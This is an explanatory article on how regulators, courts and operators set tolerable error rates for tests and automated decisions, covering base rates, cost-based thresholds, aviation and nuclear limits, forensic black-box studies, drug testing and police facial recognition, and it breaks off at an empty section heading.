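# How regulators and societies set tolerable error rates for automated decisions

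## Error rates, decision thresholds and rules for tolerating risk

A tolerable error rate is the share of wrong decisions that a regulator, court, legislature or operator accepts from a test, score or automated system. Lawyers have argued for centuries about how many guilty people may go free to spare one innocent person, and in the 1960s aviation officials began to quantify acceptable aircraft failures. The same question now arises for software that matches faces for the police, scores borrowers, flags benefit claims, reads medical scans, drives cars or answers questions. All such systems make mistakes, and safeguards such as a second test or a human reviewer remove only some of them. The residual error rate is the share of decisions that are still wrong once all practical safeguards are in place. The tolerance limit is the highest error rate that a rule allows or that a regulator or operator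 accepts.

Setting a tolerable error rate takes arithmetic and judgement about harm. The arithmetic is short, though a few of its results surprise people new to it. Judging harm is harder, mostly because false positives and false negatives tend to hurt different people.

### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive is a "yes" decision (a match, a fraud, a disease) when the truth is "no", and a false negative is the reverse. Counting either requires a reference answer that is treated as correct, such as a biopsy result or the finding of a later investigation. Reference answers can also be wrong, which makes the measured error rate wrong.

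Many automated systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which the system switches from one answer to the other. The online tutorial *Cost-Sensitive Learning* presents this threshold as a tool for trading false positives against false negatives. For example, suppose a benefits agency scores 1,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and investigates every claim at or above the threshold.

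| Threshold | Honest claimants investigated (false positives) | Frauds missed (false negatives) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| 70 | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| 90 | 5 | 60 | 65 |

With a higher threshold, the agency wrongly flags fewer honest claimants but lets more fraud through. To reduce both errors at once, it needs a score that better separates honest from fraudulent claims. The highest threshold produces the fewest total errors (last column), but the agency misses most of the fraud at that setting, which is a reason to distrust single accuracy figures.

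### Why rare conditions produce false alarms

In that example one claim in ten was fraudulent. The base rate is the proportion of examined cases that have the feature being looked for, and the meaning of a positive result depends heavily on it. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 people are ill, and a test detects 90 per cent of the ill (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of the healthy (its specificity). Of the 100 ill people, 90 test positive and 10 are missed. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 5 per cent test positive, which makes 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 people who test positive are ill, about 15 per cent. Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value.

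The same test's positive results are far more reliable when more of the people tested are ill. If 20 per cent of the 10,000 are ill, the test yields 1,800 true positives and 400 false ones, so 82 per cent of its positive results are right. An error rate measured in a specialist clinic may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a health service screens everybody. The relevant error rate is the one for the mix of cases that the system meets in real operation.

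The effect of a limit also depends on which error rate it applies to. In the first crowd, the false positives amount to 5 per cent of healthy people, just under 5 per cent of everyone tested, and 85 per cent of all positive results. A manufacturer would naturally advertise the 5 per cent figure, but someone who has just tested positive needs the 85 per cent figure to judge how likely the result is to be wrong.

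The effect becomes extreme at very low base rates. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, works through the example of a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Raising the test's false positive rate from zero to just 1 in 13,000 healthy people lowers its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, from 100 to 4.9 per cent. Missing some people who are ill has much less effect on this value, which falls only from 4.9 to 4.5 per cent when the sensitivity is cut from 100 to 90 per cent.

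### Putting a price on each error

Where the threshold should sit depends on how much each error hurts. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general principle: choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision the algebra is brief. Write p for the probability that the truth is "yes", C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on a "yes" is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

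(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. In the medical example a positive result means a 15 per cent chance of illness, so treating everyone who tests positive makes sense only if missing an ill person is more than 5.5 times as bad as treating a healthy one (495 divided by 90).

The most famous application comes from criminal law. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91, and a juror should convict only when more than 91 per cent sure. The website Quantitative Jurisprudence credits Kaplan with introducing this kind of derivation in 1968. Teichman (2018) cites Benjamin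 Franklin and the medieval philosopher Maimonides alongside Blackstone. Franklin's ratio of a hundred to one implies a threshold of 99 per cent, and Maimonides' ratio of a thousand to one implies 99.9 per cent.

American courts quote ratios of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions but decline to turn them into a standard. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that judges endorse such precise ratios yet refuse to define "reasonable doubt". They note that mock jurors in studies interpret the phrase very differently, so two defendants facing the same evidence can get different verdicts. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, the same three scholars collected ratios from the case law of all fifty states and the federal courts, and urged judges to tell jurors the percentage certainty of guilt that the ratio implies.

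As DeKay argued in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018), however, a juror who convicts when the probability of guilt is above 91 per cent will not, in general, produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. Suppose a jury that judges probabilities perfectly tries 1,000 defendants using this threshold. For 500 of them the probability of guilt is 95 per cent, so the jury convicts them all, including 25 who are innocent. For the other 500 it is 80 per cent, so the jury acquits them all, including 400 who are guilty. That is sixteen wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. If the probability for the second group had been 10 per cent, the same threshold would have acquitted only 50 guilty people, a ratio of two to one. An authority that wants a particular rate or ratio of errors therefore cannot get it by fixing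 the threshold alone; it also has to know the mix of cases it will decide.

The cost rule has other limits. It adds up costs without regard to who bears them, although a wrongful conviction harms the innocent defendant and a wrongful acquittal harms the public or the next victim. An agency could therefore minimise total cost while concentrating nearly all its false positives in one neighbourhood. The rule also requires someone to choose the two costs, and it requires an accurate probability. It sets no limit on false alarms, so it permits any number of them if the cost assigned to a missed case is high enough. It also allows no response between "yes" and "no". Teichman describes such a response in criminal law, where specially crafted offences in effect require less proof and carry lighter punishment, so that penalties roughly follow the probability that the defendant deserves them.

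### Fixed numbers and human yardsticks

A tolerance limit is the highest error rate a rule allows. An absolute standard sets the limit as a fixed number, while a comparative standard sets it relative to something else, usually a human doing the same task. A process standard sets no limit and instead requires reasonable steps against error, whatever error rate results.

Civil aviation has the best-known absolute standard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets lower acceptable probabilities for more severe failures. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, should have a probability on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The figure is 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" condition, which might kill a small number of people, and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one,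 which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition was derived from the accident record of the 1960s and a convenient round number. The British authority responsible for certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system faults together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹.

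The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition separately and is a poor guide to how often aircraft crash; the FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Absolute limits and their units differ enormously from job to job. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software in the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to meet a limit of 10⁻³ failures per demand. That number is a million times larger than the aviation figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because a protection system acts only when something else has gone wrong, whereas flight-control software runs for the whole flight. If the reactor needed its protection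 system once a year, a failure rate of 10⁻³ per demand would mean one failure in a thousand years.

A comparative standard requires a machine to do at least as well as the people it replaces, so no one has to choose an absolute error rate. This suits tasks such as driving, where society already tolerates human error. However, it requires measuring the human error rate and deciding whether to compare the machine with the average driver or with a sober, experienced one. The comparison is fair only if people and machine face the same mix of cases and are judged against the same reference answers. Even a machine that matches humans on average may make mistakes that affect different people.

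### What a clean record proves

Whichever number a regulator picks, someone has to show that the system meets it. Suppose the system gets through n independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the results at that level of confidence, which here means the p that makes the chance of a clean run exactly 5 per cent:

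(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without an error, the true rate could still be 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 error-free trials, and a single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

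The rule is reliable only if the trials are independent, they resemble the conditions of use, and someone looked for errors. A thousand near-copies of one case do not count as a thousand independent trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that reviewers who read a report of zero harms ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

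People sometimes mistake an upper bound, which is a worst case, for an estimate. Regulatory guidance on drug safety calls for the rule of three when a side effect did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make the listed frequency higher than the true one. For the very rare condition in *The First Positive*, 0 false positives in 13,000 healthy people gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate of 3 in 13,000. At that rate, only 1.7 per cent of positive results would be right. A doctor who used the bound as a precaution would tell a patient with a positive result that illness was very unlikely, which could endanger a patient who was ill. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds may backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information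 and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through.

Testing of this sort is impractical for the aviation target. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one unit. A limit of one death per ten million hours of driving would take thirty million hours without a death, which is possible for a large fleet. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, at NASA, made a related calculation for a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing does not make the method practical. Extrapolating from the bug record of one experimental program, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to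 reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

### Reasonable steps, and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers minimise errors by following process standards known as "development assurance". These require disciplined methods of specifying a design, checking it and verifying the result, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) acknowledges that the large amount of safety-critical software in service suggests that such methods work. But they yield no failure probability for the software, so engineers lack a figure they need for the fault tree, the diagram they use to combine the failure probabilities of parts into one for the whole. Teichmann notes in *Risk,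 Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the European AI Act likewise sets no numerical thresholds for harms to rights.

British safety regulation combines a fixed limit on risk with a legal duty on employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In February 1988 the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained what it took this duty to mean for nuclear power, in response to a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into Sizewell B. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the general scheme.

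Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". No benefit can justify a risk above these limits except in rare cases. Risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually require further measures unless reasonably practicable ones are available. Between these levels, people tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, such as jobs or electricity, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

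The ALARP test weighs costs against benefits but favours safety. If a safety measure costs £1.2 million and prevents harm worth £1 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it. Under ALARP, the employer can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and £1.2 million would hardly qualify. ALARP also gives operators a reason to keep improving after they meet a fixed limit, which the limit alone does not. The upper limit protects individuals from a calculation that would sacrifice them for a large enough total benefit. HSE had considered simpler schemes, but it observed that demanding the best available technology everywhere would have furniture makers working in rooms as clean as a medicine factory.

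These bands count deaths per person per year, so anyone applying them to an automated system has to convert them to a rate per encounter. If a member of the public encounters a system 1,000 times a year, keeping their annual risk of death below 1 in 10,000 means that fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters can involve a fatal error. The basis for these numbers is also weaker than it looks. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already ran.

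HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Around 2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), far below the upper limit for workers. Day to day, HSE relies mostly on established good practice, which it expects as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. It has nevertheless kept the scheme, and in June 2025 it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors with no intention of changing the principles.

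Public feeling can override the bands in either direction. In the late 1990s, gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, well within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some of the deaths occurred where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The historic risk of such activities was low, and formal licensing was normally reserved for things like explosives and nuclear plants. But a public consultation showed that people wanted controls, and the government introduced licensing for adventure centres from April 1996.

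## Forensic tests: fingerprints, firearms and workplace drug testing

HSE publishes numerical limits but seldom has to rely on them. American judges have asked for more than thirty years how often forensic methods go wrong, but no rule sets a maximum acceptable error rate. The federal programme that tests government employees for drugs, by contrast, set numerical standards for almost everything.

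### What judges ask about error

In US courts, the question of error rates dates from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. Until then, many courts had followed a 1923 test that admitted a scientific technique if specialists in the field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test and that trial judges must check whether expert evidence is reliable. Justice Harry Blackmun suggested that judges consider whether the theory has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, whether standards govern its use, how widely the field accepts it, and its "known or potential rate of error". He called the inquiry flexible, named no acceptable error rate, and did not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

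There is a decent case for not setting a maximum error rate. A method that wrongly implicates one innocent person in fifty might help a civil jury choose between two accounts of an accident, but be far too weak to support a murder conviction alone. The judge is also deciding only whether the jury may hear the evidence. But without a maximum, two judges can read the same study and rule differently, and a judge can admit a method with a poor record, or no record at all, without exceeding any limit.

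Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, changed in December 2023. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explained why in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Many courts had left the rule's reliability requirements for jurors to weigh after hearing the expert, although the testimony had to meet them to be admitted. The party calling the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts, a requirement aimed at experts who use a sound method but overstate the result. In a note to the amendment, the committee warned forensic experts against claiming complete certainty for subjective methods and asked judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible.

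"More likely than not" applies to the judge's finding that the method is reliable. It does not mean that a method may be wrong up to half the time. Each judge still decides how low a method's error rate must be for the method to count as reliable.

### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 covers an AI system's output when an expert relies on it, but it does not clearly apply when a lay witness presents the output. Furman's example is an operator who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026.

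Many commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought the rule was not needed yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already using such evidence without experts. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require, in all but exceptional circumstances, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced its output. It then decided not to publish the new version and planned to consult technologists in the autumn.

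The revised draft handles error much as *Daubert* did. The committee's note would let a party prove reliability in an exceptional case through convincing validation tests and studies "indicating a low rate of error". Even a system that nobody can explain could qualify if an expert described how it was trained and validation studies showed few mistakes. The note does not define "low", but it suggests that judges ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand and whether anyone independent of the developer ran them. Those questions may matter more than a numerical limit would.

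Rule 707 had not been adopted by December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible effective date more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as moving closer to shelving the AI evidence project. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would drop the expert-witness model for these cases. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he proposes extending it to what an AI system "told" them. His example is a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

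### Testing fingerprint examiners

Judges may ask for a forensic method's error rate, but for most of the twentieth century nobody had measured one for fingerprints. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recounts how some practitioners claimed a "zero error rate" for experienced examiners. The claim became hard to maintain after 2004, when FBI examiners wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a print from the Madrid train bombings. The FBI's laboratory began a programme of accuracy research in 2006.

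Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, left by accident at a scene, with a clean print taken from a known person, and answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* explains that they rely on expertise and have no quantitative standard for how much detail is enough. Because researchers can't measure examiners' accuracy by inspecting a formula, they treat the examiner as a black box. They present pairs of prints whose sources only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers.

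The FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research contractor, published the first large study of this kind in 2011. The researchers gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each from a pool of 744 pairs. Five examiners made six false identifications between them, which was 0.1 per cent of the comparisons of non-matching pairs. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5 per cent of the matching pairs, and 85 per cent of them made at least one false exclusion. No two examiners made the same false identification, which suggests that a second examiner working independently would have caught most of these errors.

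Police now search databases holding the prints of many millions of people, and a search that large can turn up a stranger whose print closely resembles the one from the scene. A successor study, published in 2025, examined this problem using 300 pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's national system and 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. False identifications made up 0.2 per cent of responses to non-matching pairs, and false exclusions made up 4.2 per cent of responses to matching pairs. One examiner made most of the false identifications. The newer percentages include prints that the examiner rejected as unusable, which partly explains the apparent fall in false exclusions since 2011.

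Larger databases have therefore not led to large numbers of false matches, at least among volunteers who knew they were being studied. In both studies, examiners also made far more false exclusions than false identifications. The pattern is the same for palm prints. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a study of 226 examiners with a false positive rate of 0.7 per cent and a false negative rate of 9.5 per cent. The reviewers interpret this as a preference for avoiding wrongful identifications, in the spirit of Blackstone's ratio.

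That balance comes from the habits of individual examiners, not from a legislature's decision. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* points out that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases. An examiner who has heard from the police that the other evidence is strong might accept a weaker resemblance. Innocent suspects would then face more false matches, and the jury would have no way of knowing that the examiner had lowered the threshold.

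### The Ames firearms studies

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and on cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder. Two large studies are named after the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory in Iowa. In the first, from 2014, 218 examiners made 3,270 comparisons of cartridge cases fired from 25 Ruger pistols. The estimated false positive rate was 0.94 per cent and the estimated false negative rate was 0.37 per cent.

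The second study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), was broader and deliberately harder. It covered 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. The organisers chose pistols that tend to mark poorly, many with parts made one after another on the same machinery, and steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass. Each comparison set held one questioned item and two items fired from a single known gun, and about a third of the sets were true matches. The design was "open", meaning that a questioned item might have no match, so examiners could not work out answers by elimination.

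| | False positive rate (95% interval) | False negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 0.66% (0.31–1.42%) | 2.87% (1.89–4.26%) |
| Cartridge cases | 0.93% (0.55–1.57%) | 1.87% (1.16–2.99%) |

Few examiners had error rates close to these averages. About 80 per cent of participants made no errors on bullets and about the same share made none on cartridge cases, but only 109 of the 173 made no errors on either. One examiner declared a match for 4 of 18 non-matching bullet sets. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that everyone has the same chance of error, so Monson and colleagues instead used a model that gives each examiner a separate error probability and estimates the average across the profession. A defendant would rather know the error rate of the examiner who testifies, but a few dozen test comparisons are too few to estimate it precisely.

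How well the results carry over to casework is debatable. The paper suggests that its error rates may be an upper bound, because real evidence is usually easier and participants worked without the second-examiner checks that many laboratories use. But error rates in casework could also be higher. Examiners who were unsure of their skills may have been less inclined to volunteer, and only 173 of the 256 examiners who first expressed interest took part. Those who did knew they were being studied and may have taken more care than usual.

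### What to do with "inconclusive"

The reported error rates depend on how inconclusive answers are counted. In the second Ames study, examiners made 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns. They answered "inconclusive" 1,861 times (65 per cent), made 961 correct eliminations and made 20 false identifications. Monson and colleagues kept the inconclusive answers in the total but did not treat them as errors, so the raw false positive rate is 20 out of 2,842, or 0.7 per cent (their model adjusts it slightly). Without the inconclusive answers, the rate is 20 out of 981, or 2 per cent. If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, examiners were wrong 66 per cent of the time.

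| Pairs from different guns | Inconclusives kept in, not errors | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Ames study, cartridge cases | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| Second Ames study, bullets | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Second Ames study, cartridge cases | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |

Monson and colleagues give several reasons for not counting "inconclusive" answers as errors. When a bullet is crushed, corroded or barely marked, "inconclusive" accurately describes what the examiner can see. An examiner who gives that answer makes no claim about whether the gun matches, so in their view the answer cannot be false. Allowing it also protects innocent people, because an examiner who is forced to choose will sometimes choose "identification". They argue that adding inconclusive answers to false identifications would mix serious mistakes with admissions of uncertainty.

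Critics reply that the truth is known in an experiment, so an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has shown a limit of the method that courts should hear about. Some would count these answers as errors of the process, not of the examiner. If "inconclusive" never counts against anyone, an examiner can also get a perfect score by giving that answer for every hard pair in a test, yet give definite answers on equally hard pairs in court. *Blind testing in firearms*, which reports on a programme that slips test items into a laboratory's work, holds that the answer must stay available, as a detection limit does in toxicology, but that a laboratory should investigate when an examiner gives it for a sample meant to yield a definite result.

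One proposed compromise is to ask a panel of experts whether a pair was too poor in quality to judge, and to count an examiner's answer as an error only if it differs from the panel's. This treats the panel's answer as correct, but panels also make mistakes. Monson and colleagues note that in 45 cases in the palm-print study, an examiner declared an identification when the consensus was exclusion, and that the consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

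Much of the dispute is resolved once it is clear who needs the error rate. A juror who has heard an examiner declare a match wants to know how often such declarations are false, and inconclusive answers do not count towards that figure. In the second Ames study, 20 of 1,096 bullet identifications (1.8 per cent) were false, as were 2.4 per cent of cartridge case identifications. These shares depend on the proportion of tested pairs that were true matches. If that proportion had been a tenth for bullets, instead of about a third, nearly 8 per cent of the bullet identifications would have been false.

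Inconclusive answers matter a great deal to an innocent suspect, who wants to be cleared. Examiners eliminated only 34 per cent of the non-matching bullets. Laboratory policy accounted for some of the inconclusive answers, since 7 per cent of examiners worked under rules against eliminating a gun based on microscopic marks alone.

An "inconclusive" answer also carries information that a jury may miss. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, found that firm answers were rarely wrong and that inconclusive answers were more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns. In the second Ames study, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 65 per cent of non-matching bullets and 20 per cent of matching ones, so the answer was about three times as likely when the bullets did not match. A prosecutor who tells the jury that the examiner "could not exclude"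 the defendant's gun is therefore presenting mild evidence of innocence as though it were neutral or even pointed to guilt.

### The PCAST report and its 5 per cent remark

The nearest thing to an official ceiling on error rates came not from the courts but from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers advising President Obama. In September 2016, PCAST reviewed several methods that match evidence to a source. It held that a subjective method has "foundational validity" only if well-designed black box studies have measured how often it errs. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* explains that these methods depend on human judgement, so there is little to test other than how often examiners are wrong.

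PCAST made two choices that raised the reported error rates. It excluded inconclusive answers, reasoning that prosecutors mostly use firm conclusions against defendants, and it wanted jurors to hear the 95 per cent upper confidence bound as well as the best estimate. The 2011 fingerprint study had 6 false positives among 3,628 firm answers on non-matching pairs, or 1 in 604. The upper bound for six errors is about 11.8/3,628, or 1 in 306, compared with the 3/3,628 that the rule of three would give for no errors. A smaller study by the Miami-Dade police had 42 false positives in 995, which gives a bound of 1 in 18, although most of those may have been clerical errors.

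PCAST said that a method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5 per cent, and perhaps considerably lower depending on its use, but gave no derivation for this limit. By the cost rule, the right limit depends on the harm of a false match and on how many innocent people the police check, and 5 per cent is lenient on both counts. If a laboratory compared a crime-scene bullet with guns from 100 innocent owners, that rate would produce five false matches on average.

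The ceiling had little effect on PCAST's own conclusions. Fingerprint analysis passed, even though the Miami-Dade study's upper bound was more than 5 per cent. Firearms analysis failed, although the first Ames study gave an estimate of 1 in 66 and an upper bound of 1 in 46, or 2.2 per cent. PCAST objected that only one suitable study existed and that nobody had repeated it. It dismissed most of the earlier firearms research because of its design, in which every questioned item often had a match in the set, which helps examiners avoid false positives.

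Prosecutors and examiners reacted angrily. The National District Attorneys Association accused PCAST of usurping the courts' role in deciding what evidence is admissible. Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt the recommendations on admissibility. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners objected that PCAST had ignored decades of research. PCAST asked its critics for studies it had missed, and in January 2017 it reported that these had not changed its view of firearms analysis. In 2021 the Justice Department disputed that only black box studies can establish that a subjective method is valid.

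The prosecutors were right that PCAST could advise judges but not bind them. Their complaint about neglected research was weaker, because studies that make false positives hard to commit cannot show that false positives are rare, however many such studies there are. The second Ames study supplied much of the missing replication. For fingerprints, *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) cautions that much of the recent growth in the literature concerns techniques, software and training, which bear less directly on whether examiners' decisions are accurate.

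### Drug tests, where the numbers are fixed

Federal workplace drug testing began with an executive order by President Reagan in 1986. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first mandatory guidelines two years later. The guidelines cover federal employees in sensitive jobs, and the Department of Transportation applies the same laboratory standards to pilots, lorry drivers and other transport workers.

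A laboratory first screens the urine with an immunoassay, a cheap test in which antibodies react to a drug or its breakdown products. If the result reaches a cut-off, the laboratory tests a fresh portion of the same specimen with mass spectrometry, which identifies the specific molecule and measures its concentration. HHS sets both cut-offs. For cocaine's main breakdown product, they are 150 nanograms per millilitre on the first test and 100 on the second. For marijuana's, they are 50 and 15. The second cut-off can be lower because the antibodies react to several related substances at once, while mass spectrometry measures only one. The laboratory reports a specimen as negative if it is below the cut-off on either test, even if it clearly contains some of the drug.

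Because few employees use drugs, false alarms could outnumber true positives without the second test. If the first test flags 2 per cent of 9,900 employees who do not use drugs, it produces 198 false alarms. If the second test wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand, the expected number of false positives falls to about 0.2. The second test is this effective only if the two tests fail for different reasons, so it must use a different chemical principle. Neither test can detect a mislabelled bottle, so the rules also require a documented chain of custody.

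In 1998 HHS raised its cut-off for opiates from 300 to 2,000 nanograms per millilitre because most positives at the lower level turned out to have explanations such as poppy seeds or prescribed codeine. It also added a test for a substance that only heroin leaves behind. A physician, called a medical review officer, still speaks to the employee before reporting a positive to the employer, and the employee can have a second laboratory test a reserved part of the specimen.

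The laboratories must also meet error limits. To be certified, a laboratory must analyse three successive sets of samples whose contents HHS knows. It must correctly report at least 90 per cent of the drugs in them, with no false positives. Certified laboratories must analyse further samples every quarter under similar conditions, and HHS can suspend or revoke the certification of one that fails. Federal agencies also send in disguised samples, amounting to at least 3 per cent of their specimens up to a yearly maximum, so that a laboratory cannot take extra care only when it knows it is being tested.

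HHS can write such rules because the cut-off is a physical quantity and a technician can cheaply make test samples with a known answer, such as urine containing exactly 200 nanograms of a drug. Firearms examiners have no comparable scale for how alike two sets of scratches are. But test items from known sources exist for both firearms and fingerprints, as the black box studies show, and so do blind testing programmes. Courts could ask for an examiner's results on these tests without waiting for a scale to be invented.

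In workplace drug testing, the limit of zero false positives applies only to the test samples. By the rule of three, a laboratory that has correctly cleared 100 drug-free samples could still have a true false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. Employers may also read too much into a correct positive, which shows only that the specimen contained a substance at or above the cut-off. Someone who smoked marijuana days earlier can test positive while sober at work.

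## Live facial recognition by police

Live facial recognition software scans passers-by for faces on a list. British police set the error limit for their own use of it, whereas the US Department of Health and Human Services sets limits for laboratories that other people run. Police guidance allows at most one false alert per 1,000 people who pass the camera, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) quoted the same figure when it began regular deployments in 2020. The Met now reports far fewer false alerts than that, but campaigners still object to the scanning itself.

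### From a face in the crowd to a stop

Before each deployment, the Met draws up a watchlist that includes people wanted by the police or courts and offenders living under court-imposed conditions. In 2026 its watchlists had between about 14,900 and 18,800 entries, according to *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's public log of every deployment.

Cameras on a van, lamp-post or street sign send video to software that finds each face and scores its similarity to each face on the watchlist. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* explains that the software raises an alert when a score reaches the threshold the force has chosen. Trained staff review the alert, and an officer on the street decides whether to approach the person. If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's biometric data immediately, according to a Metropolitan Police leaflet.

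The number of false alerts depends on both the threshold and the length of the watchlist, because each added face is another chance for a passer-by to resemble someone. If a passer-by who is not on the watchlist has a probability q of reaching the threshold against any one entry, a list of N entries gives a false alert with a probability of roughly N × q when q is tiny. If q is 1 in 100 million, a watchlist of 18,000 gives about one false alert per 5,600 passers-by, and a list ten times as long gives one per 560. A force that adds minor suspects to its list therefore raises the risk of a mistaken stop for everyone who walks past.

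The limit of 1 in 1,000 covers only false alerts. Missed alerts are harder to count, since nobody knows which wanted people walked by unnoticed. To measure them, a force has to put its own staff on a separate list and send them past the cameras. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* warns forces against focusing too closely on missed alerts, because the settings that catch more wanted people also flag more innocent ones. In 2020 the Met said its system identified 70 per cent of the watchlist faces it captured, according to Police Professional's *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition*.

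### Choosing the denominator

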